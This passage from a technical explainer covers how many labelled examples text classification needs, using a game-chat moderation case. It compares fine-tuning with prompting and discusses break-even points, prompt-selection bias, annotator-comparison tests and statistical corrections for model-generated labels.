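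Those results cover 23 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection that was difficult for models in 2022. The researchers used three sizes of Gemma 2, an open model from Google, and repeated each experiment five times. The table gives average test accuracy for the smallest and largest models.

| Model size and training examples | Fine-tuning only | Prompting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters, 30 examples | 27.3% | 37.2% | 55.3% |
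| 27 billion parameters, 30 examples | 62.6% | 64.6% | 72.3% |
| 2 billion parameters, about 150 examples | 50.7% | 37.6% | 67.5% |
| 27 billion parameters, about 150 examples | 72.6% | 64.2% | 81.8% |

The extra examples improved fine-tuning of the largest model by 10 points but did not improve prompting. Combining the two worked best throughout. If anything, the comparison favours prompting, because the researchers reported results for whichever number of demonstrations worked best. The first demonstration in the training prompts brought most of the benefit, and adding more than about five helped little.

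The combined method also depended less on careful tuning. When Bornschein and colleagues used the same setting for every task, the 9-billion-parameter model lost 9.5 points with plain fine-tuning on 150 examples but only one point with the combined method. Replacing full fine-tuning with LoRA made little difference to the combined method. With 30 examples, plain fine-tuning's score rose from 52.8% to 59.1% with LoRA, but the researchers also switched optimisers, so LoRA's restriction on the weights may not explain the gain.

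Most of these tasks test reasoning, such as following directions or tracking shuffled objects, and the prompts contained no instructions. With plain fine-tuning, a model therefore had to learn both the task and the answer format from 30 examples. On one task with two options, the smallest model averaged 1.4% during plain fine-tuning and 85.2% with demonstrations. Guessing would give 50%, so nearly all of its answers during plain fine-tuning were probably not valid options. Some of the combined method's advantage must come from the answer format, which a one-line instruction could have supplied.

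Eleven text classification tasks, with 50 to 100 examples each, are closer to the company's problem. On these tasks, the largest model scored 82.6% with fine-tuning, 82.5% with prompting and 86.4% with both. Combining the two methods added about four points, which is useful but half the gain on reasoning tasks. These prompts had no instructions either.

Bornschein and colleagues also tested flipped labels. In the original task, the model reads a list of steps and says whether they lead back to the starting point. In the flipped version, it has to answer "No" when they do and "Yes" when they don't. All the methods started below chance. Prompting still did poorly as examples were added, while fine-tuning and especially the combination of the two did much better. Both methods improved considerably when the prompt said, in training and testing, that the answers were reversed. A team that knows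 how its labelling standard differs from the usual one should therefore describe the difference in the prompt, even when it fine-tunes.

Another task required the model to report, digit by digit, whether a running count was even or odd. The largest Gemma model scored below 2% with up to 300 demonstrations in the prompt. It reached 100% after fine-tuning on about 100 examples, or about 30 with the combined method. Fine-tuning can evidently teach a procedure that a model doesn't pick up from demonstrations. But when the models translated from Kurdish and Bemba into English, they did slightly worse with either kind of fine-tuning than with prompting. They could already write good English, and training on so few examples seems to have slightly damaged that skill.

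### When training overtakes prompting

The break-even point is the number of labels at which a trained model performs as well as a prompted general one. Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2025), in *Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification*, estimated it for eight English datasets. They fine-tuned two small encoders, BERT and RoBERTa, on training sets that ranged from 10 texts to the full dataset. They repeated each experiment 100 times with different samples of texts and random starting points. The general models included GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 8B, which they ran 10 to 20 times.

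The comparison uses two break-even points. At the first, the fine-tuned model has a higher mean score than the prompted general model. At the second, the fine-tuned model's mean minus one standard deviation exceeds the general model's mean plus one standard deviation. A fine-tuned model at 85 ± 3 would pass this stricter test against a general model at 80 ± 1, because 82 is more than 81. The table compares the best model of each kind.

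| Dataset | Categories | Beats zero-shot on average | Beats zero-shot allowing for variance | Beats demonstrations on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 2 | 350 | 900 | 9,000 |
| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | 2 | 350 | 500 | 375 |
| CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) | 2 | 350 | 700 | 500 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) | 2 | 4,250 | 6,000 | 5,000 |
| AG News (news topics) | 4 | 40 | 60 | 300 |
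| TREC (types of question) | 6 | 30 | 50 | 250 |
| SNIPS (requests to a voice assistant) | 7 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| DBpedia (topics of encyclopedia entries) | 14 | 40 | 40 | 50 |

The paper's title and abstract give an average of 100 labels, but none of these datasets needed close to that number. Every task with two categories needed at least 350 labels to overtake zero-shot prompting, while every task with more categories needed 40 or fewer. The eight figures have a mean of 680 and a median of 195. The average of 100 seems to come from pooling results over all the models, including weak general models that are easy to overtake. A company with a two-category task that planned for 100 labels would probably stop labelling much too early.

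Variance matters most when the general model uses demonstrations, because its score then depends heavily on which demonstrations it is given. On the voice assistant requests, fine-tuning was better on average after 50 labels but never passed the stricter test, even with all 15,000 labels.

Pecher and colleagues developed one prompt on Mistral-7B and used it for every general model. Better prompts for the other models would have raised the break-even points. The researchers also fine-tuned larger models to follow the task instruction, and these did almost as well with 10 labels as with the full dataset. They attribute most of the remaining variation to the demonstrations in the prompt. On familiar tasks, a large model may need training labels mainly to learn what form the answer should take.

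### Newer models

The general models in that study date from 2024 or earlier, and stronger ones have moved the break-even points a long way. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026) compares zero-shot answers from Jev with answers from two trained models. Jev is a commercial model, released in September 2026, that returns a probability for each option instead of generating text. The trained models are DeBERTa-v3-large, a stronger encoder than the two above, and Qwen3.5-4B, an open language model fine-tuned with QLoRA. The paper counts a trained model as ahead of Jev once the 95% interval for its lead in macro-F1 lies above zero.

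| Dataset | Categories | Jev, zero-shot | DeBERTa, all labels | Break-even for DeBERTa | Break-even for Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain (hate and offensive speech) | 3 | 0.514 | 0.703 | 100–250 | 100 or fewer |
| FPB (financial sentiment) | 3 | 0.752 | 0.870 | 250–500 | 100 or fewer |
| TREC-6 (types of question) | 6 | 0.922 | 0.971 | 1,000–2,500 | 500–2,500 |
| HWU64 (requests to a home assistant) | 64 | 0.908 | 0.939 | 2,500–5,000 | 500–2,500 |
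| CLINC150 (requests to an assistant) | 150 | 0.978 | 0.980 | not reached | 500–2,500 |

On the dataset of question types, which both studies used, fine-tuning overtook the older general models after about 30 labels on average. Its average overtook Jev's only at about 765 labels, even though that comparison used a stronger encoder, DeBERTa-v3-large. The studies used different prompts and data splits, and Jev's developers have not published its training data, which may include these questions. Even so, the 25-fold increase is a good reason not to base a labelling budget on break-even points from older models.

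A small team would also need more labels than these figures indicate, because Iqbal and colleagues chose the learning rate and stopping point using separate labelled sets of 498 to 2,994 texts, which they did not count in the budget. The model that overtook Jev on hate speech with 100 counted labels also used another 1,921 for these choices. When they made the choices using only labels within the budget, Qwen no longer clearly overtook Jev on CLINC150. The two tasks with the most categories were also easier than they look, because each question offered only about 20 options and always included the right one.

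*Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (Šuppa and Kopčan, 2026) compared Jev with the original methods on 46 test sets from 23 published papers. With no labels, Jev matched or beat the original method on 12 of the test sets. On 13 tasks where Jev fell short, the paper measured how much of the gap each approach closed with 500 training labels. Fine-tuned encoders closed a median of 59%. LoRA on Qwen3.8-27B, a larger open model, closed 97% and took about an hour on one high-end graphics processor. Rewriting the questions and fitting a small classifier to Jev's answers closed 72% without changing Jev.

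Eight of the 13 tasks were chosen because unstated annotation conventions seemed to have caused large gaps, so the results favour methods that learn from labels. These methods also used 376 to 1,000 further labels for validation. Training could still fail. On a task about the order of events in news stories, the encoders averaged 30.8, below the 54.4 that Jev reached with no labels.

### How the prior changes the value of more labels

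The number of categories can't explain the break-even points by itself. Pecher and colleagues found that tasks with more categories needed fewer labels, but Iqbal and colleagues found the opposite. A better explanation is the gap between the prompted model's score and the score that training can eventually reach. In the results for Jev, that gap is 18.9 points for hate speech, 11.8 for financial sentiment, 4.9 for question types, 3.1 for home assistant requests and 0.2 for CLINC150. Across these five tasks, DeBERTa's break-even point rises as the gap shrinks.

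A simple learning curve shows why. Suppose that a trained model's accuracy after n labels is A − c/√n, where A is the best it can reach and c sets how far below that it starts. If the prompted model's accuracy is Z, the two are equal when:

n = (c / (A − Z))²

With A = 95% and c = 100 percentage points, the break-even point is 16 labels for a prompted model with 70% accuracy, 44 for one with 80%, and 400 for one with 90%. Real learning curves don't follow this formula exactly, but they also flatten out, so each extra point of zero-shot accuracy takes more labels to match than the one before.

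The better a language model's prior matches the dataset, the higher Z is and the more labels a trained model needs to overtake it. In the hate speech dataset, the two conflicted: Jev and two smaller models of the same kind gave "hate speech" an average probability of 44% to 58% on the development texts, but only 30.9% of those texts had that label. Part of what DeBERTa learned from its first 100 or 250 labels may therefore have been the base rate, which a correction to the score could have supplied with fewer labels.

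Other studies fit the same pattern. In *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025), zero-shot language models matched or beat a trained encoder on sentiment, but trained encoders beat most of them on genre and topic, where specific guidelines define the categories. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025), DeBERTa trained on 500 labelled pairs beat the best prompting at measuring how much politicians grandstand. A model trained on 500 pairs almost matched the best prompting at measuring fear in texts about immigration.

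Šuppa and Kopčan attributed most of Jev's shortfall on 18 of the 34 test sets where it fell short to a convention that the label's name leaves out. In one dataset, "incitement to violence" includes posts that promote hate groups, and Jev used the label 85 times while the annotators used it 150 times. A language model drafted these explanations and one researcher checked them, but a direct test gave them only modest support. Adding sentences that state the conventions raised scores by 2.5 points, compared with 14.4 for the full set of optimised questions, so labels seem to supply a good deal of information that such sentences don't.

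The effect of dataset size depends on whether a model starts with a prior or has to learn the task from the labels. A small encoder has to learn about insults as well as sabotage, so 50 labels would probably leave it well short of the 80% that the company's model reaches without any. A large model trained with LoRA starts near 80% and only has to learn the cases where it disagrees with the labels. However, training on noisy labels could make it worse at some of what it already does well, as in the translation experiments.

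The company's prior also matches its rule on some kinds of message and conflicts with it on others. After a few dozen examples, a trained encoder might be more accurate than the prompted model on sabotage but still less accurate overall, because it makes more mistakes with ordinary abuse. A single break-even point for the whole dataset would hide this difference. The company could use the trained model only for messages that might reveal a position and the prompted model for the rest, if it can identify those messages reliably.

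### Task descriptions as a training signal

Several rules can also fit a small dataset equally well. If all six of the company's sabotage examples mention a building, a model can fit them by learning either that hints are disruptive or that mentions of buildings are. More training on those six messages won't show which rule is right, because both rules have the same loss on them.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, address this by writing two descriptions of the task. One states the intended principle and the other a plausible but wrong one. For each labelled text, they calculate the loss on the correct label three times: with no description (L₀), with the right description (L₊) and with the wrong one (L₋). Training then minimises:

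L₀ + λ(L₊ − γL₋)

Unusually, the minus sign rewards the model for assigning a lower probability to the correct label under the wrong description. The company might pair "revealing a teammate's position is disruptive, however politely" with the wrong description "any message that names a building is disruptive". In the main experiments, γ was only 0.1, because a large subtracted loss could dominate training.

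The first test of the method used 200 sums that fit two rules. In an example such as (13, 17) → 15, the answer could be the first number plus two or the second number minus two. The right description named the number to use but not what to do with it. On new sums where the rules disagree, a model trained with ordinary fine-tuning followed the first-number rule 65.3% of the time and the second-number rule 34.7%. With the descriptions as a training signal, the model followed the intended rule 96.3% of the time when it was the first-number rule and 100% when it was the second-number rule. Training on both descriptions without the minus sign lowered these figures to 60.0% and 84.2%.

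The method also helped on real comments about gender, where a model can learn to treat words for a group as signs of toxicity. With 646 training examples, the method reached a macro-F1 of about 0.71, while ordinary fine-tuning stayed below 0.50, roughly what a model would score if it never flagged anything. With about 1,900 examples, a tenth of the training data, the method scored 0.767, slightly above the 0.761 from ordinary fine-tuning on the full set. Just adding the right description to every training example didn't help.

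The main comparison tests the models without the descriptions, so the ordinary model never sees the rule. In practice, the company would keep its rule in the prompt. Gao, Zhang and colleagues tried this only with the sums, where it raised the first-number rule score of the model trained with the right description in its prompts from 54.2% to 76.0%, still well below the new method's 99.5%. Wording also mattered, as five pairs of descriptions for the comments gave scores from 0.820 to 0.864. Nobody has shown that the method works with 50 labels, since the smallest set of real comments was 13 times as large.

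### Labels made by a larger model

A team with few labels of its own can have a large model label thousands of texts, then train a small, cheap model on them. These labels add very little information specific to the team's dataset, because they come from the large model's prior.

Xia and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to label the training texts for several tasks, then trained a small model on those labels.

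| Task | GPT-3.5 with demonstrations | Small model trained on GPT-3.5's labels | Small model trained on human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical abstracts | 63.4% | 63.5% | 64.5% |
| News topics | 88.1% | 88.3% | 92.3% |
| Bank customers' questions | 68.9% | 72.4% | 93.3% |
| Types of question | 77.2% | 81.0% | 97.8% |

The small model can slightly outperform its teacher because some of the teacher's errors are random. If GPT-3.5 mislabels one greeting in twenty, the small model gets 19 correctly labelled greetings for each wrong one and learns the general pattern. Systematic errors don't average out. If the large model labels every polite hint acceptable, the small model will learn that polite hints are acceptable, and a million more such labels would only reinforce the error. On medical abstracts, the small model loses little, since even human labels add only about a point. On question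 types and bank questions, it is much closer to its teacher than to the human standard.

Xia and colleagues improved on this by prompting GPT-3.5 for every label that might apply and having the small model select one during training. Accuracy at classifying questions by type rose from 81.0% to 87.8%. Listing the possible labels keeps the correct one available when the large model is uncertain, but not when it has high confidence in a wrong label.

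The way researchers measure success can also hide the problem. In *A Tale of LLMs and Induced Small Proxies*, Zhang, Yun and colleagues (2025) trained small models on GPT-4.1's annotations of about 5% of a collection. Where no human labels existed, they measured how faithfully the small models reproduced the large model's behaviour. A high score is useful to a team that already trusts the large model and wants to save money, but it doesn't show whether either model follows the team's own standard.

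The same paper reports results for small models trained on human labels to find names and terms in text. With 64 labelled samples, the best small model beat GPT-4o on only one of five datasets, a biological one on which GPT-4o had its lowest F1, 0.27. With 512 samples, it beat GPT-4o on three.

The company could still use labels made by the large model if it corrects that model first. It could add the rule about sabotage and a few checked demonstrations to the prompt, then confirm on other moderator-labelled messages that the answers have changed where they should. Only then would it have the large model label thousands of messages to train a smaller model. The small model would learn the corrected standard, along with any errors the correction missed.

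## What a small labelled sample can prove

Before the company lets a corrected model label thousands of messages, it has to test the model on messages that moderators have labelled and that played no part in the correction. A small test leaves a lot of room for luck. If the test messages are a random sample, the standard error of an accuracy score (roughly, how far it typically falls from the model's accuracy on all messages of that kind) is:

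√(accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / number of texts)

At 80% accuracy on 50 messages, the standard error is 5.7 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 67% to 89%. The bottom is not far above the 60% accuracy from always answering "acceptable", and the top is close to the 92% that applying the rule perfectly might score. Halving the standard error takes four times as many labels.

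### The best of 20 prompts

Choosing the prompt with the highest score adds an upward bias on top of this uncertainty. Suppose the company tries 20 prompts on its 50 messages, and each has a true accuracy of 80%. The highest of 20 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean. If the prompts made their errors independently, the highest score would therefore average about 91% (an exact calculation gives 90%).

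Prompts for the same model usually fail on many of the same messages, which reduces the bias. If their scores have a correlation of 0.7, the differences between them are √(1 − 0.7), or about 0.55, times as large as they would be if the scores were uncorrelated. The best prompt's expected score is then about 86%, an apparent gain of six points that is due entirely to luck.

### Comparing two prompts on the same messages

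To compare two prompts, the company should look only at the messages that one prompt labels correctly and the other doesn't. Suppose there are eight of these among the 50, and the new prompt is right on six and the old one on two. The new prompt leads by four messages, or eight percentage points. If the prompts were equally good, each of the eight would be a coin toss, and the probability of a split at least this uneven in either direction would be:

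p = 2 × (28 + 8 + 1) / 256 = 0.29

The three numbers in brackets count the ways to get six, seven or eight heads in eight tosses. A lead of eight points on 50 messages is therefore weak evidence. A split of seven to one would give p = 0.07, so only eight to nil would fall below the usual threshold of 0.05. On 150 messages, the same proportions would give a split of 18 to 6 and p = 0.02.

Detecting a smaller gain takes far more labels. In the ladder of control prompts, the prompt with true labels scored three points higher than the one with shuffled labels. If those two prompts differ on 10% of messages, the company would need about 860 labelled test messages for an 80% chance of a significant result. Fifty labels are too few to establish a gain of that size, even if it is real.

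A small labelled sample can establish a large change in the model's accuracy on one kind of message. The company could collect ten new messages that give away a teammate's position. If the old prompt got none of them right and the new one got nine, then nine results would have improved and none worsened, giving p = 0.004. Ten labels are enough here because these are the messages on which the company's rule differs most from the model's prior. The company should also test harmless tactical remarks, in case the new prompt flags every message that mentions a place. Neither test would measure the model's accuracy on ordinary chat.

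### Labels used to choose a prompt

Many published few-shot results depend on more labels than the reported number of examples. *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (Perez, Kiela and Cho, 2021) calls few-shot learning "tuned" when researchers use a large labelled validation set to choose the prompt or training settings, and "true" when they make every choice using only the few examples they claim to need. Labels that influence any decision about the method count as labels used. By this rule, the break-even points measured against Jev are too low because they leave out the validation labels.

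Perez and colleagues tested how well one can choose a prompt using only a few labelled examples. They used nine models with 82 million to 175 billion parameters and 41 types of factual question, such as where a person was born, with about 12 candidate prompts for each type. For leave-one-out cross-validation with five examples, they put four in the prompt, measured the probability the model gave to the correct answer for the fifth, and repeated this until each example had been left out once. They also tried a form of prequential evaluation, predicting each example from the ones before it.

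Both methods chose prompts that were 5 to 7 points less accurate than the best one. For most models, the prompt chosen by cross-validation beat an average prompt only 56% of the time and had a 27% chance of being about 13 points worse. Using up to 40 examples brought no clear improvement. For a fine-tuned model with 32 labels and 16 combinations of training settings, the settings chosen by cross-validation scored 73.0 on average, compared with 73.9 for a random choice and 77.2 for the best.

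The comparison is slightly unfair to cross-validation because the researchers identified the best prompt by its test score, so part of that prompt's lead is probably luck. The models are also very old. Current models' results vary less with the prompt, so a bad choice does less harm, but smaller differences take more labels to detect. A company with 50 labels may do best to write one clear prompt, check that the answers are readable, and save the labels for testing it.

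### Nested cross-validation

If the company does want to compare prompts, nested cross-validation lets it choose and test with the same 50 messages without counting the luck of the choice as accuracy:

1. Set aside ten of the 50 messages.
2. Use the other 40 to choose the best of the 20 prompts. If the prompts contain demonstrations, split the 40 again so that no message serves as its own demonstration.
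3. Score the chosen prompt on the ten messages.
4. Repeat this with each of the other four groups of ten, and average the five scores.
5. Choose a prompt once more using all 50 messages, and use that one.

If all 20 prompts have a true accuracy of 80%, the average in step 4 has an expected value of 80%, not 86% or 91%. This average measures how well the procedure for choosing a prompt works, and different rounds may well choose different prompts. It still comes from only 50 messages, so its standard error is about 5.7 points.

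The procedure has to include every choice that depends on the labels. If a moderator reads all 10 disagreements and writes a rule about hints, all 50 messages have influenced the prompt. Splitting them afterwards can't undo that, so the company needs new messages to test the prompt. Perez and colleagues recommend scoring the final method on the test set once if possible, and reporting how many times it was scored and which prompts were considered.

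### Choosing a model with few labels

The company may also have to choose between several models. Messages that all the models label the same way don't show which model is best, so it makes sense to label the others first. Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations*, built a method called Select-LLM on this idea. It first gives every model the same probability of being the best. It then picks a text on which the leading models disagree, has a person provide the answer, and raises the probability of the models whose answers were close to the person's.

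To choose the next text, the method adds up the following quantity over all pairs of models, including each model paired with itself, and takes the text with the lowest total:

probability of one model × probability of the other × similarity of their answers

With two labels, the similarity is 1 if the models agree and 0 if they don't. Suppose three models have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. The total is 0.50 for a message on which the first model disagrees with the other two, and 0.68 for one on which only the third disagrees. The method would select the first message for labelling, because the models' disagreement on it divides the probability evenly.

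Durmazkeser and colleagues tested the method on existing answers from 156 models across 23 datasets. On every dataset, the method needed fewer labels than the strongest rival method to find the best model, with up to 81.8% fewer.

The labels Select-LLM collects are much less useful for other purposes. The texts are unusually contentious, so a model's accuracy on them is a poor guide to its accuracy on ordinary chat. Select-LLM also leaves until last the texts on which all the models agree, so if every candidate labels polite hints acceptable, the company could find the best of its models without learning that they all break its rule.

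### Comparing the model with another annotator

Even with a precise accuracy figure, the company can't tell whether the model is good enough, because moderators also disagree with one another. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) introduces the alt-test, which compares the model with individual annotators. The test is designed for at least three people who label the same 50 to 100 texts.

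Suppose a company has three moderators, A, B and C, label the same 100 messages. For each message, it checks whether the model or A agrees better with B and C. If the model does better on 14 messages, A does better on 16 and they tie on 70, the model is at least as good as A on 84% of messages, and A is at least as good as the model on 86%.

The test then subtracts an allowance from A's figure, because people cost more than models. Calderon and colleagues used 10 points for crowdworkers, 15 for skilled annotators and 20 for experts. With an allowance of 15 points, the model's 84% has to be significantly higher than 71%. It is, with p = 0.01. With 50 messages in the same proportions, p would be about 0.05. The company repeats the comparison for B and C and adjusts for having run three tests. The model passes if it wins at least half of these comparisons.

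A model can therefore beat a moderator even if it agrees slightly less well with the other moderators than that moderator does. The size of the allowance is a judgement about cost, which the company should make before seeing the results.

Calderon and colleagues tried six models, including GPT-4o, on ten datasets. At least one model passed the test on nine of them with at least one way of prompting it. With an allowance of 20 points, the best models usually passed with fewer than 100 texts. With an allowance of 10 points, they typically needed 100 to 150. Results also varied within datasets. On images of skin lesions, every model passed on colour features but struggled with shape. A company that ran the test on all its messages together could therefore miss a failure on sabotage.

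*AltRA-Test* removes the requirement that the same people label every text. It replaces one human label per text with the model's and tests whether disagreement among the labels rises by more than an allowed margin, normally 10%. In simulations with 100 texts, it accepted 88% of models that were more accurate than the human annotators and fewer than 5% of those that were less accurate.

The paper also reports results of the test for 18 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra, on 20 datasets. Models that reasoned step by step before answering passed in 35.3% of 201 combinations of model and dataset. The figure rises to 47.3% if each model is used with whichever of up to five prompting techniques worked best. That technique was chosen using the same texts as the test, so some of the increase is probably luck. With the best single technique, a majority vote over several prompts, the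 pass rate was 41.3%.

Both tests require at least three human labels per text, or 300 labels for 100 messages. The company's original 50 messages have only one label each, so they can't be used for either test. A model also scores higher on both tests if it copies mistakes that all the moderators make.

### False differences between groups

A model that passes can still mislead a team that uses its labels to compare groups. Suppose moderators would flag the same share of messages in ranked and casual matches, but players swear more in casual matches and the model flags swearing too often. It flags 34% of 5,000 casual messages and 26% of 5,000 ranked ones. The standard error of this difference is only 0.9 points, so a difference that doesn't exist looks practically certain. Having the model label more messages would make it look even more certain, because that reduces random variation but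 not the model's bias. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) adds that models make different errors, so the result also depends on which model the researcher uses.

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often this kind of error changes a study's conclusion. They took 37 annotation tasks from published social science datasets and had 18 models label the texts, using five to seven prompts per task. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, they compared the conclusion from each model's labels with the one from human labels on the same texts.

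The table gives the results for the best model, one of the smallest, and labels assigned at random.

| Source of labels | False positives | Missed effects | Effects in the wrong direction | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% | 31.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% | 50.3% |
| Random labels | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% | 52.6% |

The best models therefore led to wrong conclusions in about 31% of cases. The first column covers hypotheses where the human labels showed no significant difference, and the next two cover those where they did. The 31% figure is the overall risk, which is half the sum of the three columns, so the two groups of hypotheses have equal weight.

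High accuracy did not prevent these errors. On one task, deciding whether tweets were relevant to a topic, a model had an F1 of 0.96 but led to wrong conclusions for 16% of the hypotheses. Agreement among the human annotators did not predict the risk of a wrong conclusion either, and Baumann and colleagues found that doing well on the alt-test did not guarantee reliable conclusions.

Some of the wrong conclusions are less serious than they sound. The study treats an effect as real if the human labels give p below 0.05, so a change from 0.049 to 0.051 counts as an error. Errors were most common near that threshold, where false positives approached 70%, but they remained common far from it. The models also date from early 2025 or before. Newer ones may do better, though the gains from larger models were already shrinking. Moving from 8 to 70 billion parameters lowered the risk of error for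 Llama by only five points.

By choosing the right combination of model and prompt, a researcher could get a statistically significant difference for 94.4% of the hypotheses where no real difference existed, and for 69.7% using only the seven best models. Baumann and colleagues recommend registering the models and prompts in advance and reporting the results for all of them. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes registering the analysis for a model that isn't out yet, so that nobody can have tried prompts on it.

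### Human labels alone or mixed with the model's

Baumann and colleagues also tested what a team can do with a limited number of human labels. Using 100 human labels and no model labels gave false positives about 10% of the time. Adding the model's labels for the remaining data raised that rate to 30% to 40%, because 100 correct labels hardly change the average of several thousand biased ones.

The 10% figure makes small samples look slightly better than they are. Random labels did even better on this measure, at 8%, because they rarely show a significant difference of any kind. Similarly, a team with 100 labels makes few false discoveries partly because it finds few significant differences at all. The case for human labels is stronger with 1,000 of them. Using those labels alone reduced the overall risk to about 20%, lower on average than with any method that used a model's labels.

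Human labels can help a team choose which model to use. Picking the model that did best on the labelled texts lowered the risk by about four points compared with always using GPT-4o.

### Correcting the model's average

A team can use the model's labels for every text without accepting their bias if people check a random sample. The simplest correction is:

estimate = model's average over all texts + average of (human label − model label) over the checked texts

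Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) note in *No Free Lunch* that it is equivalent to the difference estimator, which survey researchers have long used. The estimate is right on average no matter how biased the model is, because the second term measures the bias and removes it.

Suppose the model marks 30% of 10,000 messages as disruptive. The company draws 100 of them at random, and moderators label these without seeing the model's answers.

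| | Moderators: disruptive | Moderators: acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: disruptive | 18 | 13 | 31 |
| Model: acceptable | 4 | 65 | 69 |
| Total | 22 | 78 | 100 |

The model marks 31 of the 100 and the moderators mark 22, so the model overestimates the share by nine percentage points in the sample. Subtracting nine points from 30% gives a corrected estimate of 21%.

The standard error can be calculated by counting each of the 13 false alarms as −1, each of the four misses as +1 and every agreement as 0. These values have a variance of 0.17 − 0.09² = 0.162, so the standard error is √(0.162 / 100), or 4.0 points. With the 100 human labels alone, the company would estimate 22% with a standard error of √(0.22 × 0.78 / 100), or 4.1 points, so adding the 10,000 model labels reduces the standard error by only 0.1 points.

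The model adds so little because the company still has to estimate the model's bias from 100 messages. With 17 errors, the difference between the human and model labels varies almost as much from message to message as the human labels do (variance of 0.162 compared with 0.172). The model's average over all 10,000 messages is very precise, but adding an imprecise correction makes the final estimate imprecise too.

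### When the model adds more

The company can do better by trusting the model only as far as the checked messages justify. Moderators confirmed 18 of the 31 messages that the model flagged and marked four of the 69 that it didn't. Applying those rates to the 30% and 70% of all messages gives:

0.30 × 18/31 + 0.70 × 4/69 = 0.215

The estimate is now 21.5%, and the standard error falls to about 3.4 points. When labels have only two values, this is essentially the weighted form of prediction-powered inference, which multiplies the model's contribution by a number estimated from the checked texts, here about 0.52.

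Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) show in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* that, when there are many unchecked texts, the weighted form saves a share of human labels roughly equal to the square of the correlation between the human and model scores. The correlation here is 0.58, so the saving is about 34%, and 100 checked messages are about as informative as 150 would be without the model. Gao and colleagues developed the method for comparing translation systems, where the relevant correlation is between the human and model differences in score on the same text. For samples too small for the usual normal approximation, they propose a paired permutation test, though it relies on stronger assumptions about the symmetry of those differences.

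A more accurate model helps much more. If the model had made only five errors in the 100 messages, four false alarms and one miss, even the simple correction would have a standard error of 2.2 points. The company would need about 350 human labels to match that without a model. But accuracy alone is not enough when a label is rare. With a base rate of 5%, the errors of a model that is 95% accurate can vary as much as the human labels do, and then the simple correction doesn't help.

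The weighted form also loses some precision in small samples, because the company has to estimate the weight from the same few labels. For normally distributed data, Mani and colleagues prove that the weighted form beats human labels alone only if the correlation between human and model labels exceeds 1/√(n − 2). This threshold is 0.10 with 100 checked texts and 0.24 with 20. They also found that using the same labels to choose the weight and calculate the estimate tends to make confidence intervals too narrow. Splitting the labels avoids this but raises the thresholds to 0.14 and 0.35. The company's correlation of 0.58 is well above these thresholds, though they are only a rough guide because disruptive-or-not labels aren't normally distributed.

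### Which messages to check

The correction fails if the company checks only convenient or suspicious messages. If moderators review only what the model flags, they will never find the four misses. Some messages can have a higher chance of being checked than others, as long as the company knows those chances. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) introduced design-based supervised learning, which gives more weight to checked texts that had a lower chance of selection. The company could check 50 of the 3,000 flagged messages and 50 of the 7,000 others. Each checked message would then represent 60 flagged messages or 140 unflagged ones. At the error rates in the table, this would lower the standard error to about 3.1 points.

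The paper tested the method on 18 social science classification tasks, and its confidence intervals contained the right value about as often as they should. But the method requires the full collection to be available from the start, so the company would need a new sample if players began to communicate differently. The method also corrects only averages and comparisons, not the labels on individual messages. The company could therefore report that about 21% of messages are disruptive, but it wouldn't have enough information to hand out penalties because it wouldn't know which of the flagged players did nothing wrong.

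The method also assumes that the human labels are right. If the moderators who check the messages make mistakes, the correction moves the estimate towards their mistakes. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) deals with this by applying the correction twice. Ordinary annotators label a random sample, and an expert decides the final label for a random subset of it. The expert's decisions correct the annotators' labels, which then correct the model's.

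The expert can concentrate on messages where annotators disagree but must also review some of the others. If the expert reviews one in five of the messages they agree on, each of those counts five times. This avoids the distortion caused by relabelling only the disputed messages in a test set. In simulations, the method reduced the typical error by 10% to 17% compared with using the expert's labels alone. Those simulations had 50,000 texts with about 5,000 in the human sample, so the gain may not carry over to a company with 100.

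### The price in missed effects

Corrections of this kind prevent false discoveries by showing the uncertainty, but many real effects then stop being significant. Baumann and colleagues found that two such methods, one of them design-based supervised learning, greatly reduced false positives. The other method brought the false positive rate to the nominal 5% with as few as 100 human labels. But the corrections also increased the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points compared with mixing human and model labels without correction.

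For example, suppose the share of disruptive messages really is eight percentage points higher in casual matches than in ranked ones, and the company checks 50 messages from each group. If the model's errors vary as much in each group as in the table, the simple correction leaves a standard error of about eight points on the difference, and the company would find a significant difference only about 17% of the time. Without correction, an eight-point gap in the model's labels would look certain whether or not it was real.

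To have an 80% chance of detecting the real difference, the company would need about 840 human labels without the model, 790 with the simple correction or 560 with the weighted one.
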